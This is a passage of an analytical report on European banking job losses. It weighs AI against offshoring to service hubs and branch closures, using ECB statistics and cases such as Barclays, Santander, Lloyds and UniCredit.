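A bank can also cut costs and jobs in one country by moving work to another, without reducing the total amount of labour. ING's service hubs have roughly 14,000 full-time-equivalent staff, who provide over 1,000 services to 35 countries. ING lists lower costs and fewer staff outside the hubs among the benefits.

The incentive to move work to a lower-wage hub can be strong. In a hypothetical example, a bank employs 100 clerks in Amsterdam at €70,000 each, or €7 million in total. If AI raises their output by 30%, the bank can do the same work with 23 fewer clerks and save €1.6 million. If it instead moves the work to a hub where a clerk costs €25,000, and needs 110 clerks there because they are new to the job, its costs fall to €2.75 million. That saves €4.25 million, even though each worker produces less.

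Once the work is in the hub, AI saves the bank less money. The same 30% gain would let the bank cut 25 of the 110 clerks and save only about €0.6 million, before paying for the software. A bank that has already moved its routine work abroad may therefore be in less of a hurry to automate it. But hubs collect similar work from many countries, so one tool can serve all of them, which is partly why ING uses hubs.

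How such a move affects Morgan Stanley's forecast depends on which jobs its analysts counted. If the 2.12 million covers the 35 banks' employees worldwide, moving 100 jobs from Amsterdam to Manila does not reduce the total, which rises by ten in the example above. If it covers only jobs in Europe, the same move counts as a loss of 100. Moving the jobs to Slovakia, Poland, Romania or Spain would not reduce the total under either definition, although Amsterdam would still lose them.

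The hubs may also face later cuts. According to 凤凰网's *渣打CEO回应AI失业潮* (2026), Standard Chartered's cuts will fall most heavily on its operations centres in Chennai, Bangalore, Kuala Lumpur and Warsaw, of which only Warsaw is in Europe. If that report is right, most of the bank's 7,800 job cuts could count towards a forecast about "European banking jobs" even though fairly few would be in Europe.

ING credits its hubs with raising the output of its mortgage, KYC and wholesale-lending staff. If the bank moved the easier files to the hubs and gave the teams standard procedures, output per employee would rise without any new technology. ING also uses AI in the same processes, and its figures do not separate the effect of AI from the effect of the hubs. To separate them, it would have to publish output per employee for the same kind of file in the same place, before and after a team got the AI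 software.

### Disputes over whether AI is the cause

Barclays' announcement produced the clearest argument about causes, partly because its chief executive, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, seemed to support both sides on whether AI was to blame for the 5,000 job cuts. Norman reports that he said AI was driving the "bulk of efficiency gains" but also called it "the icing on the cake not the cake". He also credited years of investment in modernising and harmonising the bank's systems, so he may have meant that the new systems were the cake and that AI added most of this year's improvement on top.

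The union Unite took the second remark as an admission. Its general secretary, Sharon Graham, said Barclays had used AI as an "excuse to discard its loyal and long-suffering workforce", according to Cameron. She wanted the bank to train people so they could stay, and did not object to the technology itself. Barclays replied that it was investing £150 million in employees' skills by 2030. That is about £1,500 for each of its roughly 100,000 staff over the whole period, which would pay for some courses but probably not for retraining many payment clerks as data engineers.

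Barclays' history supports the union's suspicion. Fortune (2024) reports that the bank also cut 5,000 jobs in 2023, when generative AI was too new to have replaced many bank employees. Finextra reported that Barclays attributed some of that year's British cuts to fewer layers of management and better "technology and automation capabilities", and that Unite called the cuts "disgraceful". The number, the explanation and the union's reaction were much the same as in 2026.

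AI may still have played a part in the later cuts. A bank that has already removed 5,000 jobs should find the next 5,000 harder to remove, and AI may have made that possible. The developers are a plausible example, because AI now writes a great deal of code. The view of Carsten Maple, the Warwick professor, seems about right. He told Cameron that AI investment was beginning to influence employment at banks but that it would be a mistake to attribute all 5,000 cuts to it.

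Employers' statements are weak evidence of AI's part in job cuts. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that American employers cited AI for 21% of the job cuts they announced in 2026 up to September, more than any other reason. The figure reflects what companies say, and they have reasons to exaggerate AI's part to investors but can also have reasons to play it down. Winters had to apologise for his remark about low-value human capital, and Hong Kong's banking regulator asked Standard Chartered whether it was using AI as a pretext for layoffs, according to 凤凰网. After that, other chief executives might well prefer to talk about simplifying the organisation.

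Winters denied that the plan was about cutting costs. Norman recounts that on the same day, the head of another bank told journalists he saw no material effect of AI on jobs. The banker's name is not public, so it is hard to know what his bank had tried. Santander's plan, as reported by S&P Global, is more useful evidence because it includes a figure for AI's contribution, but that figure combines costs and income and does not measure the effect on jobs.

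Jason Napier, the UBS analyst, raised a more basic doubt in December 2025, saying that banks "aren't delivering improved efficiency yet". He didn't doubt the technology itself, and advised anyone unconvinced to spend more time with the tools. In May 2026 Venkatakrishnan said much the same about Barclays: AI's "fundamental impact" was coming, but he didn't quite see it yet. Five months later, when he also had to explain 5,000 job cuts, he credited AI with most of the bank's efficiency gains.

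## How job losses from branch closures differ

Morgan Stanley's analysts cited both AI and branch closures as reasons to expect fewer jobs, but banks were closing branches long before software could read documents such as payslips. A bank may cut a branch adviser's job and a payments clerk's job in the same year, but it reaches the two decisions in different ways, which affects who loses a job, where they live and how much warning they get.

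### From fewer visits to a closed branch

Suppose a branch in a small town costs €600,000 a year, including pay for seven employees, and customers visit it 60,000 times. Each visit costs the bank €10. Then most customers switch to the app and visits fall to 24,000. The bank still needs a manager, a safe and someone at the counter, so its costs hardly change and each visit now costs €25. The bank can shorten opening hours or let one person go, but a branch can't shrink much further and stay open. Eventually the bank closes it and cuts all the remaining jobs at once.

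FStech's *UK bank branch network shrinks as lenders double down on digital* reports that the share of Britons using digital channels for banking rose from 33% in 2020 to 59% in 2024, while branch visits kept falling. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, attributes this to customer demand. Demand probably explains most of it, though customers whose branch has just closed have little choice but to use the app.

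Busy branches can close too. Ara (2026) attributes branch closures in Spain to mergers, the disappearance of the savings banks and cost cuts. If two banks with branches on the same square merge, the new bank needs only one of them, however many customers each had.

When software takes over some of a central services team's tasks, the office stays open. If it does a tenth of the work of a 70-person payments team, the bank needs seven fewer people, as many as worked in the branch. But all 70 still have work to do, so no particular seven jobs have disappeared. The bank reduces the team by leaving posts empty as people retire.

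| | Branch closure | Automation in central services |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Fewer visits, or a merger | Software takes over tasks |
| Occupations | Counter staff, advisers, branch managers | Clerks, KYC and AML analysts, middle-office staff |
| Place | Towns and suburbs | Headquarters and service hubs |
| Timing | A fixed date for each site | Gradual, often over years |
| Redeployment | Nearby branches, or advice by phone and video | Other central teams, or branches after retraining |
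| Effect on customers | Immediate and visible | Often unnoticed, unless service gets faster or goes wrong |
| Reversal | The bank needs premises and has to win customers back | The bank needs people who know the old work |

The contrast between small towns and headquarters is less simple than the table shows. Ara reports that Spain's most populous regions, Catalonia, Andalusia and Madrid, have the fewest branches per inhabitant, while thinly populated Extremadura and Aragon have among the most. But branches per inhabitant is a poor measure of how far people live from a branch. Ten thousand people in a Madrid suburb can walk to the same branch, while the same number in Aragon may live in 20 villages. Closing a village branch removes only a few jobs, but they may be the only bank jobs for miles. A clerk in Milan whose team shrinks has many more employers to choose from.

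Branch staff tend to know when their branch will close, while central-services staff may learn only that their bank aims to shrink by 2028 or 2030. Wilson, in *Lloyds Banking Group to close 158 branches in 2026*, reports that the group has also scheduled eight closures for 2027.

The public also has more of a say in branch closures than in cuts to central services. When a British bank decides to close a branch, LINK, which runs the country's cash-machine network, assesses the effect on the community and may recommend a banking hub, a counter that several banks share. Nobody makes a comparable assessment when a bank halves the team that registers mortgages. According to LINK's *Bank branches & Banking Hubs* (2025), it had recommended 225 hubs by May 2025, about one for every eight of the 1,879 branch closures counted by March. A hub replaces only part of a branch. Which?, a consumer organisation,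 reports in *Bank branch closures* (2026) that most hubs close at weekends and that each bank usually sends a representative one day a week. It also cites research by the charity Age UK in which 75% of people aged 65 and over wanted to do at least some of their banking in person.

Neither kind of loss is easy to reverse, but central-services work sometimes comes back. UniCredit decided to bring its back-office work for securities services in house in Italy and Germany, after mostly outsourcing it in Germany. FF News' *UniCredit to Internalise Back-office Activities for Securities Services* reports a gain of over 200 jobs, more than 140 of them in Germany. These jobs are new to UniCredit, but its former suppliers may have lost as many.

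### Branches and bank employees since 2008

The ECB counts bank "offices", meaning all of a bank's physical locations in a country, and most people call this total the number of branches. Each percentage in the table is the change from the figure to its left.

| | 2008 | 2019 | Latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU branches | 237,701 | about 163,000 (−31%) | 122,889 in 2025, without Britain |
| EU bank employees | 3.26 million | just over 2.6 million (−20%) | over 2 million in 2023, without Britain |
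| Euro-area branches | 186,000 | – | 109,000 in 2022 (−41%) |
| Euro-area bank employees | 2.24 million | – | 1.75 million in 2022 (−22%) |
| UK branches | – | 10,410 | 6,870 in 2024 (−34%) |

FinTech Futures' *Infographic* (2017) gives the EU figures for 2008, and the European Banking Federation's *Banking in Europe 2020* (2020) gives those for 2019. Both sets of figures include Britain, which has since left the EU, so subtracting the latest figures from them would count British branches and bank staff as losses. The Malta Bankers' Association's *EBF Publication Banking in Europe* (2024) gives the rounded staff figure for 2023.

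The end of 2020 is a fairer starting point for the EU without Britain. It had 143,158 branches then, according to an ECB release reprinted by Debrecen Sun. By the end of 2025 that number had fallen by 14%. British banks closed branches more than twice as fast. City AM's *UK banks carry out sweeping branch closures as customers go digital* (2025) takes the British figures in the table from the Office for National Statistics, which also counts building societies and credit unions.

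Legran, Tuomikoski and Spitz, writing for the ECB's data blog, found large differences between euro area countries. Latvia lost almost nine in ten of its bank branches between 2008 and 2022 and 56% of its bank staff. Ireland was the only euro area country where the number of branches stayed roughly the same.

More recently, branch and staff numbers have not always moved in the same direction. In June 2025 the ECB reported that bank staff numbers had risen slightly in 2024 for the second year in a row, although branches were still closing. It thought the long decline in staff might have levelled off. But in 2025 staff numbers fell by 0.80% and branches by 2.62%, according to the ECB's *EU structural financial indicators* (2026). Staff numbers fell in 16 of the 27 EU countries, so the drop was not limited to one large country. One year is too short to tell whether the long decline has resumed.

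The two ECB releases give 127,264 branches for 2024 and 122,889 for 2025, a fall of 3.4% rather than 2.6%. The ECB must have revised the 2024 figure down by about 1,000 between releases, so subtracting one release's total from the other's would overstate closures in 2025 by about that number.

### Why the figures don't give the number of jobs lost per branch

The ratio of jobs lost to branches closed varies too much between periods to be a reliable estimate of how many jobs each closure eliminates. In the EU between 2008 and 2019, banks lost about 660,000 jobs and 75,000 branches, or nearly nine jobs per branch. In 2019 alone, they lost about 43,000 employees and 10,000 branches, or just over four jobs per branch. For 2024 the ratio is negative, because staff numbers rose while branch numbers fell.

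Estimates of job losses from branch closures vary so much because the staff figures include everyone who works for a bank. If a bank closed 50 branches, lost all 350 employees there, and hired 600 engineers and anti-money-laundering analysts in the same year, it would report 250 more staff.

Multiplying branch closures by the average number of employees per branch can greatly overstate job losses. In 2008, euro-area banks had about 12 employees for every branch. If each closure had removed 12 jobs, banks would have cut 924,000 jobs as they closed 77,000 branches by 2022, almost twice the 490,000 they actually cut. By 2022 there were 16 employees per branch. The remaining branches may well be larger, but many of those employees work at head office and don't serve branch customers.

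Changes in company structure can also alter the staff count without anyone being hired or dismissed. In 2019 the number of bank employees in Italy rose by 6,163. The European Banking Federation explains that a large bank had absorbed a service company from its own group, whose staff then became bank employees. The total would otherwise have fallen. The ECB leaves out locations of group companies that are not banks, so the staff count can fall when a bank moves its back office into a separate company.

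Austria's longer record is a useful check because it comes from a single country. DBnomics' *Banking structural statistical indicators*, which republishes ECB data, shows that Austrian banks had 4,589 domestic branches in 1999 and 3,109 in 2020, a fall of 32%. Their staff fell by only 10% over a longer period, from 73,511 in 1999 to 66,009 in 2025. Staff numbers rose to 78,754 at some point in between, although the number of branches never exceeded its 1999 level.

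A better estimate would come from following the employees of closed branches for a few years and comparing them with similar employees whose branches stayed open. No public study seems to have done this for Europe's large banks. The best substitute is a closure programme where the bank has said how many jobs were affected.

### Santander UK, Lloyds and Banco BPM

*UK Banks Map Out 2026 Branch Closures as Digital Use Surges*, on Particle.news, reports that Santander's British bank confirmed 44 closures, most scheduled for 2026, putting about 291 roles at risk. That is 6.6 roles per branch, which is believable for a town branch. Particle.news only collects other outlets' reports, so the figure deserves some caution.

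The 291 people "at risk" did not necessarily all lose their jobs, because Santander still had to consult the union and could offer some of them other posts. If half of them moved elsewhere in the bank, 3.3 people per branch would lose their jobs. But a redeployed employee often takes a vacancy that would have gone to an outside candidate. If an adviser moves to another branch and the bank cancels its advertisement for that post, she keeps her job but the bank still has one post fewer.

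Redeployment also gets harder as the network shrinks. An employee whose branch closes can usually commute to the next one, if it stays open. Santander had already said in March 2025 that it would close 94 of its 444 British branches, City AM reports. After two rounds of closures, the nearest vacancy is likely to be further away. This matters most to part-time staff, because the journey is longer relative to their working day.

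Lloyds is closing many more branches than Santander. Wilson reports that the eight closures planned for 2027 bring its total to 166 across its Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland brands. If each of these branches had as many staff as Santander's, about 1,100 roles would be at risk. But Lloyds's branches may be larger, or it may have reduced their staff before deciding to close them, so this figure is only a rough guide.

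A bank can also cut branch jobs without closing a branch. In February 2026 the Italian bank Banco BPM announced 1,200 job cuts across its national branch network and 75 new positions, according to a factsheet from Eurofound (2026). It expected to complete the plan by the end of the year, following an agreement with the unions. Many of its employees are close to retirement, which makes the cuts easier to carry out. A branch that goes from eight employees to six still counts as one branch in the ECB's statistics.

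### UniCredit in Italy

UniCredit shows that a bank can cut central services while adding branch staff. Its workforce in Italy fell from over 37,300 in 2015 to 27,450 in October 2024, according to Za's Reuters report, *UniCredit inks jobs deal with unions in corporate centre downsizing*. The earlier cuts fell heavily on the branches. Andrea Orcel, who became chief executive in 2021, later said it was time to lighten the central offices instead, Business Recorder reports.

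Casadei reports in *UniCredit, new generation relay with 505 departures and 494 hirings* (Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper) that central functions fell from 52% of UniCredit's Italian staff to 30%, while the network rose from 48% to 70%. "Network" seems to mean more than branches, because UniCredit also counts staff who serve large companies and very rich clients or advise customers remotely.

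Ilaria Dalla Riva, UniCredit's chief operating officer in Italy, said in Casadei's *UniCredit hires 500 young people and brings 7 out of 10 bankers* that 51% of the bank's staff worked in central functions in 2021. Since then, she said, 8,000 people had left and 5,000 had been hired, all into the network, while 1,000 had moved from central functions to the business. UniCredit now has about 30,000 staff in Italy, so these figures imply about 33,000 in 2021.

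On that basis, central functions shrank by nearly half, from about 16,800 people to 9,000, while the network grew from about 16,200 to 21,000. For these figures to be consistent, roughly 6,800 of the 8,000 departures must have come from central functions. Dalla Riva says central functions became 20% smaller, but a cut of that size would have left them with about 45% of all staff. She probably meant that their share of staff fell by 20 percentage points.

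It is harder to say how much of this was due to automation. UniCredit says centralising and automating back-office work freed the equivalent of 2,500 people's time over four years, and that those people now deal only with customers. If all that time was saved in central functions, it would explain about a third of the fall of 7,800. But only 1,000 people moved from central functions to the business, so much of the time may have been saved in the branches, for example when a central team took over advisers' paperwork. In that case, automation and centralisation together might explain as little as an eighth of the fall.

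The rest probably has several causes. In its *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), UniCredit says it has removed 45% of its organisational layers since 2020. It has also used "near-shoring" to organise operations and technology across its 13 banks, which may have moved some central work out of Italy. UniCredit also redesigned many roles, and some employees may have moved to a different category while doing much the same work.

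AI can have played only a small part in the early years of this shift. In July 2026, Orcel presented the AI-based redesign of KYC, onboarding, corporate lending and transaction monitoring as part of the bank's current plan. He said the previous plan mostly involved cloud computing, shared systems and near-shoring. S&P Global reports that UniCredit expects AI and other technology to lower its costs by 1% a year until 2028. The Italian figures therefore show that a bank can cut central functions by nearly half in about four years, but they are weak evidence of AI's effect there.

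### How UniCredit moved people

The unions had some influence on who left. In 2024 UniCredit asked for 1,600 departures in Italy and settled for 1,000, according to Eurofound (2024). The bank agreed to retrain 600 central-office employees, the same number by which it reduced the departures. Za reports that 200 of them were to move to branches as early as the following year, and that the other 400 would move as the bank digitised its central functions, mostly to branches that earlier cuts had left short of staff.

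Those 600 people were to move to different jobs once their work was automated. But the bank could offer them branch work only because it had previously cut its branches so heavily. At a bank whose branches were fully staffed or closing, a clerk whose work had been automated would have had fewer jobs to move into. Automation and branch closures can therefore make each other's job losses worse, because each reduces the vacancies available to people affected by the other.

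Most of the growth in the network, however, came from new recruits. The deal at the end of 2025 provided for 505 departures and 494 hires, including 436 young apprentices for the sales network. A union put the replacement rate at 102%, which is correct only if the 494 hires are compared with 484 full-time equivalents. By headcount, the rate is 98%. Casadei's *UniCredit, agreement with trade unions for 1,130 hirings and as many exits* describes a later agreement that allows 1,130 older employees to leave voluntarily and provides for the same number of hires.

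Central services can lose jobs even when a bank replaces every employee who leaves. If a 61-year-old payments clerk retires in Milan and a 24-year-old joins a branch in Bari, the bank's headcount is unchanged, but central services have lost a job. Total headcount also understates the change at UniCredit, whose Italian workforce shrank by about 9% in four years while its central functions shrank by almost half.

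The choice to keep branches is partly political. Orcel told an Italian parliamentary committee that UniCredit had about 2,000 branches in the country and had kept its commitment not to withdraw from any community. He spoke a few months after the government's conditions had blocked the bank's attempt to buy Banco BPM, so he had a reason to stress its local roots. UniCredit could still close one of two branches in the same town without breaking that commitment.

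According to eFinancialCareers, Morgan Stanley's May note has UniCredit's back office falling from 50% of staff to 25%. Those figures can't be for Italy in 2026 if the bank had already reached 30% there. They may cover the whole group, which has some 70,000 employees. If so, and if both sources count the same functions, about 65% of UniCredit's staff outside Italy would have to work in central functions. That is high, but possible if the group has moved operations from Italy to other countries.

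The 50% could also be the Italian starting point from 2021, which someone later mistook for a current figure. The group-wide explanation seems more likely, because the bank's new target would make little sense as a halving of a share it had already cut to 30% in Italy. But it is unclear from the account of the note what the figure covers, so the two sets of figures can't yet be treated as steps in the same decline.

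Orcel plans to use a similar method at Commerzbank. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Commerzbank*, he told a conference in November 2026 that the cuts would start at the top and leave the lowest levels intact. He expected 5,000 departures in Germany over three to four years, alongside some hiring. The departures are presumably part of the 7,000 job cuts UniCredit has announced at the bank. If he keeps to this plan, managers will be more likely than clerks to lose their jobs, which is almost the opposite of what one would expect if routine work were cut first.

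### Where the two kinds of loss overlap

Closing a branch also removes some work elsewhere in the bank. Staff no longer have to prepare banknotes for the branch in a central cash centre, check its till against the accounts, or manage its lease and alarm. The cash may still need handling, because local shops have takings to pay in. If they use the post office instead, its staff take over some of the work that bank employees used to do.

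Paper forms also link branches to back-office work. When an elderly customer fills in a transfer slip at the counter, a clerk or a scanner has to turn it into a payment. When she uses the app, she types in the details herself, so moving her online can eliminate a small back-office task without AI.

Other work moves to call centres. Suppose the branch with seven employees answered 1,500 questions a month, and 10% of them now go to the call centre, where each takes eight minutes. That adds 20 hours a month, about a seventh of one full-time job. The app handles most of the rest, or customers give up asking. If the bank then adds a chatbot, it may not need even those 20 hours. UniCredit uses generative AI to support advisers at Buddy, its remote service in Italy. A good remote service also makes it easier to close the next branch, so AI can contribute to a closure even when the bank attributes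 it to falling visits.

The department where a job is lost doesn't reliably show what caused the loss. When branch closures make a cash-centre employee redundant, central services loses a job for reasons unrelated to AI. AI may be the main reason a front-office adviser loses her job if her customers now ask a chatbot instead. Morgan Stanley's analysts expect most cuts to fall in central services, but that doesn't mean AI will cause most of them.

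### How many of the 212,000 jobs could be in branches

The Financial Times report, as reprinted in The Irish Times, does not divide the forecast between AI and branch closures, so 212,000 is most safely read as an upper limit on the jobs the first forecast attributes to AI, not an estimate. A rough calculation can also show whether closures are large enough to matter.

If EU banks keep closing 2.62% of their branches a year, about 15,300 will close in five years. Santander's British closures put 6.6 roles at risk per branch. At that rate, the EU closures would put about 101,000 roles at risk, almost half of the 212,000 job cuts in Morgan Stanley's forecast. But many of these branches belong to small local banks outside Morgan Stanley's sample, and some of the staff will move to other posts. If the 35 lenders in the sample own half the branches and redeploy half the staff without cancelling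 other vacancies, closures would eliminate about 25,000 of their jobs, or 12% of the forecast. Under either estimate, most of the forecast cuts could still fall in central services.

The result depends heavily on the pace of closures. If EU banks closed 34% of their branches in five years, as British banks did, the same method would give an estimate of about 276,000 roles at risk, more than the entire total in the first forecast. The analysts presumably expected slower closures or much more redeployment, because otherwise central services could hardly account for most of the cuts.

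A 10% fall in staff by 2030 would not by itself show that AI was the cause, because banks have cut jobs that quickly before. Between 2008 and 2019, EU banks cut staff by about 2% a year, or nearly 10% over five years. Those cuts came amid a financial crisis, mergers, branch closures and older kinds of automation, before generative AI was available. A similar fall by 2030 could still be largely due to AI, because the decline paused in 2023 and 2024 and something would have to restart it.

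The top of the May range would be harder to explain without AI. A 20% cut over five years means losing about 4.4% of staff a year, more than twice the earlier pace. If branches keep closing at the current rate, even the high estimate of 101,000 lost branch roles would account for only about a quarter of the 424,000 jobs.
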